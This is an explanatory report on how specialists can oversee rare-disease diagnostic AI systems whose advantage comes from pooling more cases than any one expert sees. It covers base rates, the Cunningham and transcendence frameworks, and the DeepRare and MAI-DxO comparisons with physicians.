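# Human oversight of AI that beats individual experts by pooling cases

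## The problem: a model that has seen more cases than its overseer

Human oversight of AI means that a person or body, the overseer, is responsible for accepting, correcting or stopping what an AI system produces. In medicine this has mostly meant case review, in which a specialist checks each answer before anyone acts on it. Case review works less well for systems whose advantage over individual experts comes mainly from drawing on more cases than any one person will ever see. Rare disease diagnosis is the clearest example.

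When Kyra was nine, her mother noticed in a karate class that she no longer got as low in her stances. She was also slowing down at soccer and walking on her toes. Her paediatrician could not find the cause and sent her to a specialist. By 13 she used a wheelchair and depended on a ventilator, and the tests and consultations went on for nearly two decades without a diagnosis. About a week before her 28th birthday, a genetic counsellor called to tell her the diagnosis. OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026) describes her case. In a study with Boston Children's Hospital, one of the company's language models had worked through her genetic and clinical data and proposed a cause, which specialists then reviewed and a certified laboratory confirmed.

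The cause was a frameshift variant in the HSPB8 gene, a small insertion or deletion of DNA that changes how the rest of the gene is read. HSPB8 encodes a protein that helps muscle cells clear away damaged proteins. In Kyra's disease, a form of myofibrillar myopathy, abnormal protein structures build up in the muscle fibres and weaken them. The condition has thirteen numbered subtypes, and the HSPB8 form is the last, MFM13 (Gurunathan, 2026, *Updates in Myofibrillar Myopathies (MFMs)*).

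Very few people are known to have the disease. *AI model helps some patients get diagnoses after years of uncertainty* (Anthony, 2026) cites the charity CureMFM13 for a figure of 60 published cases. *Molecular, cellular, and clinical aspects of myofibrillar myopathy* (Zhou, Marchesi and colleagues), a review that members of the same charity helped to write, counts at least 24 affected people in at least 11 families. The charity may know of patients whom the review leaves out, but otherwise the two figures conflict. On either count, a neurologist could work a whole career without seeing a patient with the disease. The recorded cases also vary widely. The youngest patient fell ill at six and others in their fifties, and about a third have trouble breathing.

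The limits of individual experience don't explain the whole delay, though. Researchers first described the frameshift form in 2016, when Kyra was about 18, so no specialist could have named the disease for roughly the first half of her search. Even after 2016, a specialist who knew the HSPB8 gene would probably have associated it with a different condition, because its most studied mutations mainly damage nerves.

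Alan Beggs directs the Manton Center for Orphan Disease Research at Boston Children's, where the study took place. In OpenAI's *How AI Helps Solve Medical Mysteries at Boston Children's Hospital* (2026), the record of a public event, Beggs says of himself and his colleague Catherine Brownstein, "Neither one of us knows about all 8,000 characterized disease genes". He adds that the model has information about them. Brownstein told Anthony, "A human has to review everything that the AI does."

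Both statements are reasonable, and together they create the problem. Case review has authority because we assume the reviewer knows the field at least as well as the person or model under review. That assumption holds when a senior physician checks a junior colleague's diagnosis, but it may fail when a specialist checks a model with a large pooled edge (the part of its advantage that comes from drawing on more cases than the specialist has seen). If it fails, it is unclear what case review can still accomplish.

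An overseer who has seen fewer cases than the model can still check some of its proposals, because checking is easier than finding. Brownstein describes the ordinary work as hours spent on a single variant, in databases and in the literature, often only to rule it out. In Kyra's case, once the model had named the HSPB8 variant, the Manton Center could look it up, read the papers and send the matter to a laboratory without anyone there having to think of it first. That check worked because a laboratory could settle the question. But much of what a diagnostic model offers is a judgement of how likely something is, such as whether a finding is a coincidence or which of two candidates justifies a painful biopsy. These judgements rest on frequencies, and a reviewer who doesn't know the frequencies can follow every step of the reasoning and still not know whether the conclusion is too strong. It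 is also unsafe to assume that doubt will make the reviewer careful, because *How AI Is Speeding Up the Diagnostic Odyssey for Rare Diseases* (Spichak, 2026) reports automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when the available evidence is against it.

### Rare diseases

The World Health Assembly, the governing body of the World Health Organization, repeats a description of a rare disease as one that affects fewer than 1 in 2,000 people in its resolution *Enfermedades raras* (2025). According to the resolution, more than 300 million people live with rare diseases, of which more than 7,000 are known and 70% begin in childhood. *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 80% of rare diseases are genetic in origin and cites an estimate that researchers discover 260 to 280 new ones a year.

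A family doctor with 2,000 patients should expect to have fewer than one with any given rare disease, and will never see a case of most of the 7,000. But the 300 million people with a rare disease are nearly 4% of the world's population, so if rare diseases were spread evenly, about seventy of the doctor's patients would have one. A doctor can therefore easily gain experience of rare diseases in general but will rarely have any with the disease a particular patient has.

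Diagnosis is slow, although estimates of the delay differ. Zhao and colleagues give an average of more than five years, and Spichak almost five. *Repercussions of Diagnostic Delay in Rare Diseases*, a literature review, reports an average of 4.8 years among 324 patients in Galicia, about a third of whom waited five years or longer. *Diagnostic delay in rare diseases in the Campania region* covers the largest group, 7,909 patients in southern Italy, and finds the lowest mean, 3.4 years, with 46% waiting more than a year. The Campania figure measures the time from first symptoms to diagnosis, so it leaves out people who have not been diagnosed. That is a serious omission, because OpenAI estimates that roughly half of people with rare diseases remain undiagnosed after extensive testing and specialist review. Any such average would have excluded Kyra until the week of the telephone call.

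The Galician study names physicians' lack of knowledge or clinical experience of rare diseases as the main reason. It also lists the shortage of reference centres and limited access to genomic testing. A model that draws on many cases could help with the lack of experience, but it would not help patients who cannot get a genome sequenced.

### What a finding is worth

Knowing many cases matters in diagnosis partly because the same finding can mean quite different things in different groups of patients. An invented example shows how. Suppose that 1,000 people come to a muscle clinic and that 10 of them have a certain disease. The base rate, which is how common the disease is in this population before anyone knows anything about the individual, is 1 in 100. The clinic measures a marker in everyone's blood, with these results:

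| | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker high | 9 | 99 | 108 |
| Marker normal | 1 | 891 | 892 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The marker is high in 9 of the 10 people who have the disease, so its sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the test detects, is 90%. The marker is normal in 891 of the 990 people without the disease, so its specificity, the share of people without the disease whom the test correctly clears, is also 90%. But only 9 of the 108 people with a high marker have the disease, so the positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct, is about 8%.

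The likelihood ratio says how much a finding should move a diagnostician. It is the number of times more often the finding occurs in people with the disease than in people without it: here 90% divided by 10%, which is 9. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then takes a simple form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the number of people who have the disease with the number who do not. Before the test they are 10 to 990, or 1 to 99. Multiplying them by 9 gives 9 to 99, or 1 to 11, which is one patient in twelve, as in the table. A normal marker has a likelihood ratio of 10% divided by 90%, or one ninth, and lowers the odds to 1 to 891. A doctor can multiply by the ratios for further findings in the same way, but only if the findings are independent of one another both among people who have the disease and among those who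 do not. Toe-walking and trouble with low karate stances may well be two signs of one weakness, in which case a doctor who used the full ratio for each would count that weakness twice.

If a referral centre uses the same marker and 100 of every 1,000 of its patients have the disease, the prior odds are 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio is still 9, so the posterior odds are even, and half of the patients with a high marker have the disease. In the general population, a disease that is as common as it can be while still counting as rare affects 1 in 2,000 people. The prior odds are then 1 to 1,999, and fewer than one in 200 people with a high marker would have the disease. The difference comes entirely from the base rate, because this example holds sensitivity and specificity fixed. In practice, they stay only roughly constant.

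A specialist reviewing a model's estimate could use all the same facts from the patient's file as the model and give the marker the same weight, yet the two could still arrive at 8% and 50% because they started from different base rates. Nothing in the file would show which estimate was right, because that depends on other patients.

*The Spectrum of Small Heat Shock Protein B8 (HSPB8)-Associated Neuromuscular Disorders* (Rashed, Nath and Milone, 2025) describes the prevalence of Kyra's disease, MFM13, as unknown because so few families and single cases are on record. The model therefore can't have had a reliable base rate for it either. Any advantage it had most plausibly came from having the disease on its list of candidates at all. In the odds form, a diagnostician who has never heard of a disease in effect gives it prior odds of zero, and multiplying those odds by any likelihood ratio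 still gives zero.

### Three things called oversight

When Brownstein says that a human has to review everything, she means case review. People also use the word "oversight" for deciding when a system may be used and for monitoring its results. A hospital might do one of these well and neglect the others, and each requires different knowledge.

In case review, the reviewer checks whether the model's answer is right for a particular patient. This requires more knowledge of the disease than the other two do, so it is the most vulnerable when the model has learned from more cases than the reviewer has seen. But only in case review can the reviewer examine the patient, and they may notice something that the model was never given.

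A hospital, a regulator or the developer usually decides when a system may be used, before any particular patient arrives. The base rate matters to that decision. The Boston study applied its model to cases that specialists had failed to solve. ThinkRare, an algorithm at the Children's Hospital of Eastern Ontario that Spichak describes, scans the records of several hundred thousand children and flags a few for genetic assessment. Rare genetic disease is presumably far more common in the first group than in the second, so a system with the same sensitivity and specificity would raise many more false alarms for each correct answer if a hospital moved it from the first group to the second. Permission to use a system in one setting should not carry over to another without fresh evidence. OpenAI likewise does not offer its own results as evidence that patients or clinicians should use its models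 for diagnosis.

Monitoring compares many of a model's past answers with what turned out to be true. The person doing it doesn't need to know much about muscle disease, but does need to learn the correct diagnosis eventually in enough cases. Spichak reports 21 new diagnoses from ThinkRare and a "70% success rate". If that is the share of flagged and tested children who proved to have a rare disease, it is a high positive predictive value. It doesn't show the algorithm's sensitivity, because finding out how many affected children it missed would require testing children it did not flag. The Boston researchers did not measure how much work false positives created for reviewers; OpenAI calls for audit logs and for forward-looking studies that would measure it. When a disease has only a few dozen known patients, nobody can monitor a model's record on that disease alone. The audit has to cover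 many diseases together, and a good average may hide a poor record on some of them.

This report first covers where the advantage from pooling cases comes from and how large it is. It then examines what a specialist reviewer can judge without base rates, how doctors behave when they can see a model's answer, and when they should defer to it. The last part covers ways to check the model that don't depend on the specialist having seen as many cases: confirmatory tests, audits of outcomes, teaching what the model has learned, and institutions that pool cases themselves.

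## How pooling cases produces an advantage

Suppose a disease affects 1 person in 100,000 and a doctor sees 10,000 different patients in a career. The doctor can expect to see 10,000 ÷ 100,000 = 0.1 cases. The chance of seeing at least one is 1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10%. The doctor would need to see at least two to find out that patients with the disease can differ, and the chance of that is about 0.5%. A collection of 50 million patient records should contain about 500 cases.

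Referral improves these odds. A centre that received every such patient from a region of five million people would see about 50 of them, and a specialist there could know the disease well. Referral is a way of pooling cases, but it depends on the referring doctor suspecting roughly the right kind of disease.

Between them, the doctors of those 50 million people have seen the same 500 cases. If 5,000 doctors had treated 10,000 people each, about 475 of the doctors would have seen the disease, nearly all of them only once. A doctor who has seen one patient can say whether that patient walked on their toes, but not how often patients with the disease do. The doctors have that information collectively, but each has too little of it to be of much use.

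Real pools are often much smaller than 500 cases per disease. RareArena, a dataset by Chen and colleagues (2026), contains 49,760 published cases of 4,597 rare diseases, or about 11 per disease. Hospital records cover far more people, but the cases in them are hard to find. According to *MIMIC-RD* (2026), a benchmark built from hospital notes, more than half of the disease codes in Orphanet, a reference database of rare diseases, have no direct equivalent in the ICD codes that hospitals use. A search of 50 million records by ICD code could therefore miss most of the 500 patients.

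### Four grades of outperforming people

*An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) distinguishes four grades of "better than a specialist". Let a be the correct answer to a question, âᵢ person i's answer, n the number of people, and E the average over all questions. To reach a grade, the model's average squared error must be no larger than the quantity listed for that grade in the table.

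The last column shows an invented example. Specialists in muscle, skin and kidney disease each estimate probabilities for the same cases, which are split equally among the three fields. Each specialist's estimates are 1 percentage point too high in their own field and 5 points too high in the other two.

| Grade | Whom the model must match | Error to match | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | The average person | (1/n) Σ E[(a − âᵢ)²] | 17 |
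| Medium | The average of everyone's answers | E[(a − (1/n) Σ âᵢ)²] | 13.4 |
| Strong | The best single person overall | minᵢ E[(a − âᵢ)²] | 17 |
| Super-strong | Whoever is best on each question | E[minᵢ (a − âᵢ)²] | 1 |

Suppose a model learns from all three specialists' reports. It answers muscle, skin and kidney questions much as the relevant specialist would, but it imitates them imperfectly and is off by 2 points on every question, so its squared error is 4. That is far lower than any one specialist's error over the whole set, so the model reaches the strong grade. It doesn't reach the super-strong grade, because on every question one of the specialists is closer to the truth, and even a perfect imitation would only tie with that specialist.

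A model may beat specialists just by pooling what they know. No specialist can then match it on every question, but some specialist could have given any particular answer, and an overseer who doubts that answer has to find that person.

Cunningham points out that the medium and strong grades cannot be ranked. If two people are wrong by the same amount in opposite directions, the average of their answers is exactly right and beats them both. But if only one of them is wrong, the average is worse than the other's correct answer.

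Opposite errors can cancel out, which matters a good deal when estimating frequencies. Suppose that 60% of patients with a disease have a certain sign, and that ten doctors have each seen one patient. If they go by their own experience, six will say that the sign is always present and four that it never is. All ten are badly wrong, but their answers average 60%. Pooling raw observations, rather than expert judgments, can therefore beat every individual on a single question just by counting. The ten doctors could confirm the figure together by adding up their patients, though none could confirm it from memory alone.

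Deduction, like counting, can get more from a pool than any one person put into it. Cunningham gives an algebraic example, to which I have added numbers for illustration. One person has observed that x + y + z = 8 and that x − y + z = 4, and can work out that y is 2. Another has observed that x + y + z = 8 and that x + y − z = 6, and can work out that z is 1. Neither has enough information to work out x − y − z, but anyone with both sets of observations can work out that it is 2.

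### Denoising, selection and generalization

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways a model can outperform everyone it learned from, and test each one. They built a network of facts about fictional entities, so that no language model could have been trained on the facts before. They then gave simulated experts partial and sometimes false knowledge of the network, generated paragraphs from what each expert believed, and trained language models on those paragraphs.

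In denoising, all the experts cover the same topics and make independent mistakes. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts, the trained model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. This is possible because about 20 experts agree on the right answer, while the other 80 are split among many wrong ones.

This works only if the model gives its most probable answer. A language model assigns a probability to each possible continuation, and a setting called temperature controls whether it picks in proportion to those probabilities or nearly always picks the most likely one. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transcendence* that if every expert is equally likely to have labelled any input, a model that picks in proportion reproduces the average of its experts and cannot beat the best of them. At low temperature, the model in effect takes a vote among the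 experts and gives the answer with the most support.

"Transcendence: Generative Models Can Outperform The Experts That Train Them" describes a chess model that played better than the people it learned from. The model learned to predict the next move from written records of online games between players rated up to 1,000, without being given the rules. At low temperature, it played at a rating of around 1,500. Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions, which fits the idea that weak players play reasonably until they blunder, and that they blunder in different positions.

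A model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in those players' moves. They suggest that a 1,000-rated player resembles a 1,500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1,500-rated player does not resemble a 2,000-rated player in this way. Medical errors are often shared across experts. If every textbook gives the same wrong age of onset, a vote among readers will too. Zhang and colleagues also say that denoising is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not.

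Selection can cope with shared errors, provided that people write mostly about what they know. Abreu and colleagues gave each expert correct knowledge of only 1% or 10% of the network, concentrated in certain areas. With enough experts the model became almost perfectly accurate, and it did better the more closely the experts kept to their own areas. For two experts, A and B, the condition is

E[(r_A − r_B)(g_A − g_B)] > 0

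where r is the quality of an expert's answer to a question and g is the probability that a text on that question comes from that expert. In words, whoever answers a question better must also tend to write more about it. Medical literature probably meets this condition fairly well, since specialists in muscle disease write most of the papers on muscle disease. It is less clear that patient forums or general health websites do.

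Generalization lets a model answer some questions that no expert can. Each test question combined two facts, such as who a certain person's employer is and where that employer was born, and no expert knew both. The researchers trained a model on the single facts and on up to 80,000 two-fact examples that individual experts did know. It answered 34% of the new two-fact questions correctly, compared with 20% for a baseline that relied on simple statistical shortcuts. Varying the wording of the single facts raised this to 37%. When the model wrote out the intermediate step, it got more than 60% right.

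An overseer's position depends on whether the answer came from denoising, selection or generalization. After denoising, some people already hold the right answer, at least when it is a name and not a frequency. They can't tell from their own judgement that they are right, but a fresh vote among them would show it. After selection, at least one expert knows the answer and the difficulty is finding that expert, while after generalization nobody knows it.

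This last case changes when the model writes out its steps. Abreu and colleagues note that once the model names the intermediate link, the problem becomes one of selection, because each link is known to some expert. A geneticist could confirm that a variant disables a certain protein, and a neurologist could confirm that patients without the protein develop a certain weakness. If both are right, the conclusion follows, however the model arrived at it. If the model gives only the conclusion, no human can check it from existing knowledge, so the overseer needs some kind of test.

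### Telling a pooled edge from better reasoning

When a model beats a specialist, the score alone doesn't show whether the model gained its advantage by pooling cases or by reasoning better from the same knowledge. The simplest way to find out is to pool people's judgements too. In *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015) combined the independent judgements of 101 radiologists on 182 mammograms. Randomly drawn groups did better than their best member. Single radiologists caught 76.2% of cancers on average, while groups of five caught 86.1% with about the same rate of false alarms, given a suitable threshold for the number of votes needed to recall a patient.

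The radiologists thus reached the strong grade without any AI. Likewise, Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, found that combined lists of diagnoses from groups of nonspecialists beat individual specialists on cases in the specialists' own fields. If a model beats single doctors but only matches such groups, pooling alone could explain its advantage.

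When there are only two possible answers, a majority vote of radiologists helps only if each is right more than half the time, because all the wrong votes go to the same answer instead of scattering as they did in the simulation. A small panel also adds little experience of very rare diseases. Among nine doctors with 10,000 patients each, the chance that at least one has seen a disease that affects 1 in 100,000 people is about 59%. For a disease that affects 1 in a million, it is about 9%. A model that beats such a panel on the rarest diseases may therefore do so only because it has learned from more cases.

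Researchers can instead give the experts reference works. Zhao and colleagues compared DeepRare, a system in which a language model searches medical sources and earlier cases, with five physicians who could use search engines and reference materials but not AI. DeepRare still did better, so the physicians did not do worse simply because they had no access to the facts. The result does not show that DeepRare reasons better, because a physician has to suspect a disease before looking it up, whereas DeepRare can search for patients with similar findings. A stricter comparison would give the physicians the cases that DeepRare retrieved.

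Another way to measure the advantage from pooling is to remove the model's access to the cases. When Zhao and colleagues measured what each part of DeepRare contributes, retrieving similar cases helped greatly when many existed. When there were few, general medical knowledge and a step in which the system rechecks its own hypotheses kept up its performance. *RareAgents* (2024) describes a comparable system whose accuracy fell by 12.4% without its long-term memory, but by only 2.6% without its simulated team discussion and 3.3% without its medical tools. *End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025) uses a more selective test that removes only the stored cases that resemble the patient too closely. All these tests give a lower bound on the advantage from pooling, because deleting a database doesn't remove what the language model learned from published cases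 in training.

Sorting results by the number of known cases avoids that problem. As cases become scarce, an advantage from pooling should shrink more than an advantage from reasoning. *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) came close to this test by sorting patients by how common their disease is. The table gives Recall@1, the share of cases in which the system ranks the correct diagnosis first.

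| | 1 in 100,000 or more common | Rarer than 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model | 39.2% | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large one, reasoning off | 48.2% | 18.6% |
| Matching tool | 31.4% | 25.6% |

The matching tool compares a patient's findings with stored disease profiles and does little that anyone would call reasoning, so a language model that cannot beat it has not shown that it reasons better than a lookup. *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* (2026) likewise found that traditional tools outperformed the language models it tested on 5,213 published cases. When Jiang and colleagues turned on DeepSeek's step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose by only 1.9 percentage points on the very rare cases that the model answered in both modes. The gap between the small model and the large one was 14 points,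 which suggests that what a model has learned matters more here than how long it reasons, although large models also differ from small ones in other ways.

However, how often people write about a disease can differ from how common it is. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) reports that language models' accuracy on clinical jargon correlates strongly with how often a term appears with its meaning in their training text (between 0.56 and 0.72). Those frequencies hardly correlate with how often the terms appear in hospital notes (0.15). According to Jiang and colleagues, the RareArena researchers found no decline in accuracy with rarity itself and attributed the differences in accuracy to how often the medical literature mentions a disease.

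Jiang and colleagues tried to separate the two by comparing diseases with the same number of cases in their collection. The gap between more common and rarer diseases was about 15 percentage points, compared with 16 before matching. But a second version of the comparison had only 13 matched pairs of diseases, and the number of cases in one collection is a rough measure of what a model has read. Jiang and colleagues do not claim to have settled the question. DeepRare's results for diseases with ten or fewer cases cannot settle it either, because Zhao and colleagues counted cases in their test set, not worldwide.

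### Small pools and biased pools

Suppose that researchers know of 20 patients with a disease and that 12 of them have a certain sign. The obvious estimate of its frequency is 60%. If the 20 are a random sample of all patients, the Wilson interval, a standard way of putting a margin of error on a proportion, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

If 12 of 20 patients had the sign, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for the proportion with the sign would run from about 39% to 78%. If 300 of 500 had it, the interval would run from about 56% to 64%.

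This uncertainty carries over into the diagnosis. If the sign also occurs in 5% of people without the disease, its likelihood ratio could be from about 8 to 16, so the posterior odds are uncertain by a factor of two after a single finding. A model that has read every paper on the disease cannot narrow the range, because the papers don't describe any other patients. The uncertainty is even greater because the 24 recorded patients with Kyra's disease come from as few as 11 families. Members of one family share a variant and much else, so they provide less information than unrelated patients would.

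Published cases are not a random sample either. Doctors write up patients they have managed to diagnose and think are worth describing. *MedCaseAgent* (2026) sorts case reports into rare diseases, known diseases that appear in an unusual form, unprecedented presentations and standard teaching cases, and all but the last group are presented as unusual. Selection can also favour typical cases. Zhao and colleagues describe the cases in research papers as "often typical and well-documented", and DeepRare ranked the right disease first in 78% of one such set but in only 29% of a set drawn from hospital records. Hospital notes are also messier, so selection may not explain the whole difference.

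Collecting more cases does not remove this kind of error. Suppose 60% of patients have the sign, but doctors are twice as likely to recognise and publish a case that has it. For every 100 patients, the 60 with the sign then count double and the 40 without it count once, so the sign appears in 120 of every 160 published cases, or 75%. With 500 published cases, the interval would run from about 71% to 79%, which is narrower than a smaller pool would give but still excludes the true 60%.

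A pool may also contain the same patients twice. In the data that Jiang and colleagues used, the paper reporting a very rare case was often also a source for the disease's stored profile, so the matching tool was partly comparing patients with descriptions of themselves. When the researchers removed findings that rested only on the patient's own source paper, the tool's Recall@1 on very rare diseases fell from 49.4% to the 25.6% in the table. A stricter control, which probably removes too much, reduced it to 5.2%. For 29.9% of the very rare cases, a frequency in the profile was based on exactly as many patients as the test collection contained with that disease, which suggests that someone had calculated it from those same patients. If an overseer finds the same percentage in a model's answer, a database and a journal article, all three may therefore rest on one small group of patients.

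## How rare-disease systems compare with specialists

DeepRare outscored experienced rare disease physicians on the same cases, so it is a good system to examine for an advantage gained by pooling cases. Zhao and colleagues published the system in *Nature* in February 2026, with tests covering 2,919 diseases.

### How DeepRare works

DeepRare is a set of programs coordinated by a language model (DeepSeek-V3 by default) that keeps a running memory of what the other programs find.

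It first turns the patient's notes into terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard vocabulary of more than 18,000 abnormalities. A language model picks out the findings, and another program looks for the closest standard term to each. That program represents every phrase as a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that phrases with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. The similarity of two vectors a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

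similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| |b|)

If no term reaches 0.8, DeepRare drops the finding. It should keep "walks on her toes", because the vocabulary has a term for it, but it might drop a mother's remark that her daughter no longer gets as low in her karate stances.

DeepRare then uses the terms to search the web, the medical literature and reference works such as Orphanet. It also searches for similar patients in a bank of 67,795 diagnosed cases, each stored as a list of terms. It shortlists the 50 most similar cases, reorders them with a model trained on medical searches, and discards those that a smaller language model classifies as irrelevant. Two older diagnostic tools and a language model without search also list up to five possible diseases each. If the patient has had genetic sequencing, a program called Exomiser ranks the gene variants by how likely they are to explain the illness.

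The coordinating model uses all this to list candidate diseases, then tries to confirm or refute them with a second search. Because this search starts from the names of the candidates, not from the patient's findings as the first did, it can turn up a feature that is typical of a disease but absent in the patient. If no candidate survives, DeepRare searches more widely and begins again. Otherwise it gives a ranked list with an explanation and links to its sources, which specialists mostly judged accurate. The same model proposes and rejects candidates, so the second search is not an independent review.

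### Five physicians and 163 cases

For the comparison with physicians, Zhao and colleagues started with 200 cases from Xinhua Hospital in Shanghai and excluded 37 that physicians thought had too little documentation. Five physicians with at least ten years' practice in rare diseases worked on the other 163. They could use search engines and reference works but not AI, and could list up to five diagnoses per case. In the table, Recall@5 is the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis is among the first five.

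| | DeepRare | Physicians' average |
|---|---|---|
| Recall@1 | 64.4% | 54.6% |
| Recall@5 | 78.5% | 65.6% |

DeepRare ranked the right disease first in 105 cases (64.4%), and the average physician did so in about 89. The 95% Wilson interval for DeepRare's rate is about 57% to 71%, and the physicians' average is just below it. The lead is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The gap in Recall@5 may also be slightly inflated, because DeepRare gave five diagnoses, while physicians could stop earlier if they felt confident.

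Beating the physicians' average earns only the weak grade in Cunningham's scheme, because it doesn't show whether DeepRare would beat the best of the five or their combined list. Barnett and colleagues found that combined lists from nonspecialists could beat individual specialists, so a combined list from five specialists might have closed much of the ten-point gap.

DeepRare and the physicians received the same list of standard terms, taken from outpatient notes, and neither saw the patients. The comparison was fair in that both had the same information, but the format suits a program built to compare lists. Physicians had to work without the order in which symptoms appeared, the response to treatment and anything they might have noticed in person.

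Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis*, measured how much such a list can leave out. They tested RareSeek-R1, a language model they had trained for rare diseases, on 4,306 hospital records. It ranked the right disease first in 68.4% of cases when it read the whole record, but in only 19.2% when it had only the features that a program had extracted. Part of that difference may have little to do with diagnostic skill, because all the patients already had a definite diagnosis and some records included genetic findings, which can nearly reveal it. Even so, the difference is about five times as large as DeepRare's lead over the physicians. The Xinhua comparison therefore doesn't show who would do better with a full record or when seeing a patient.

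New evidence about the patient also helped DeepRare. Adding genetic data raised its Recall@1 from 39.9% to 69.1% for 168 Xinhua patients with sequencing results. Other people's pooled cases can help interpret a patient's variants but can't show which variants the patient carries.

### What the case bank contributes

Zhao and colleagues also tested language models without the rest of DeepRare. On average across five public datasets, GPT-4o alone ranked the right disease first in 26.1% of cases, compared with 54.7% as part of DeepRare. DeepSeek-V3's rate rose from 27.0% to 56.9%. Since the choice of model made little difference, most of the gain must come from what DeepRare adds: past cases, documents, diagnostic tools and the second search.

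Case retrieval helped most where the bank held many similar cases, but the test may understate the value of pooling. A web search can also return published case reports, so some of the gain credited to documents may come from cases. One of the two older tools, PubCaseFinder, also matches patients to published reports. DeepRare therefore has several ways to get the same kind of evidence, and the gain from the case bank alone does not measure the full advantage of pooling cases.

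The bank may also have given DeepRare a more local advantage, because it includes 4,845 earlier cases from Xinhua, the hospital that supplied the 163 test cases. The researchers sensibly split the hospital's cases by date, using older ones for the bank and recent ones for testing, but a disease that Xinhua sees often will still appear often in the bank. A search for similar patients therefore partly reflects the hospital's own base rates, which a physician with a search engine cannot look up.

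If local cases matter, DeepRare should have a smaller advantage at other hospitals. Among patients with sequencing results, it beat Exomiser by 13.2 percentage points at Xinhua and by 5.6 at a children's hospital in Hunan, which had no cases in the bank. This fits the explanation, but the difference could also be due to chance, since each hospital contributed fewer than 170 patients, or to differences in the patients and their diseases. This matters for oversight because a local advantage would be the easiest kind for an overseer to share, since the hospital already has the records and could count them.

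The results for diseases with ten or fewer test cases are harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues report the share of these diseases for which each system's Recall@1 was above 80%:

| System | Share of diseases |
|---|---|
| DeepRare | 31.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model | 26.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23.5% |
| Baichuan-M1, a smaller medical model | 2.5% |

A disease with five or fewer test cases passes this threshold only if the system gets every case right, so a disease with a single test case passes on one success. DeepRare leads DeepSeek-R1 by only about five points here. We should expect a small lead if the bank held few similar patients, but a disease with few test cases may still have many patients in the bank.

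### Where DeepRare goes wrong

Three rare-disease specialists reviewed each of 200 randomly chosen cases in which DeepRare's top five diagnoses did not include the correct disease.

| Kind of failure | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gave findings the wrong weight | 82 | 41% |
| Chose a disease with nearly the same features | 77 | 38.5% |
| Chose a different disease with a related underlying process | 31 | 15.5% |
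| Got a medical fact wrong | 5 | 2.5% |
| Misused a source it had found | 5 | 2.5% |

In one example, DeepRare gave too much weight to a positive test for antinuclear antibodies, which has a low likelihood ratio because these antibodies occur in many conditions and in some healthy people. It gave too little weight to a very low level of the enzyme alkaline phosphatase, which has a high likelihood ratio because it points much more specifically to one disease.

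A likelihood ratio compares two frequencies, but DeepRare doesn't use its tens of thousands of cases to count how often each finding occurs. It retrieves a few similar patients and has a language model weigh the evidence. The cases wouldn't be enough to calculate the ratio anyway, because all of the patients have a rare disease. They could show that a finding is more common in one rare disease than in another, but not how often ordinary patients have it. The pooled cases therefore seem to help more with getting a disease onto the list than with judging how strongly the evidence supports it.

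Better weighting might not have prevented the second kind of failure. DeepRare often confused CTCF-related disorder with Cornelia de Lange syndrome, two genetic conditions that look alike but have different molecular causes. A specialist with the same list of features might also be unable to tell them apart, but a genetic test could.

Errors of fact and misused sources together account for only 10 of the 200 failures. An overseer who checked only DeepRare's facts and references would therefore have missed about 95% of these failures.

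DeepRare's accuracy also varied between specialties. It ranked the right disease first in 66% of kidney and urinary cases but in only 31% of lung and breathing cases. A lung specialist deciding how far to trust it should not rely on its overall average.

### MAI-DxO and the choice of opponent

Microsoft's MAI-DxO has a much larger lead over doctors than DeepRare has, but the doctors it was compared with were generalists. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes a test built from 304 difficult cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A doctor or an AI system starts with a few sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests before committing to a diagnosis. A language model with access to the full case file supplies the answers. If someone orders a test that isn't in the file, the model invents a plausible result, because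 replying "not available" would hint that the test was the wrong one to order. Physicians reviewed 508 of the model's replies and flagged eight as possible problems, but decided that none gave away the diagnosis.

This is closer to clinical work than a list of features, because choosing what to ask is part of the task. MAI-DxO does this by having one language model play five doctors. The first keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities, and the second chooses the tests that would best distinguish them. The third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, the fourth objects to expensive tests that would add little, and the fifth checks the panel's work for consistency.

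Physicians from the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience, solved 20% of the cases. MAI-DxO, running on OpenAI's o3 model, solved 80%, or 85.5% when the researchers set it up to favor accuracy over cost. But o3 alone solved 78.6%. In the cheaper setting, MAI-DxO cut o3's estimated cost of diagnosis from $7,850 to $2,397 per case but raised its accuracy by just over one percentage point.

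Nearly all of that lead over the physicians was therefore present in o3 itself. The comparison doesn't show whether the lead came from the cases in o3's training data, other medical knowledge or better reasoning. o3 may also have memorized the published answers, though the researchers kept the 56 most recent cases for a separate test partly to check for this. The panel of five simulated doctors is also not a pool of patients, because all five use the same model.

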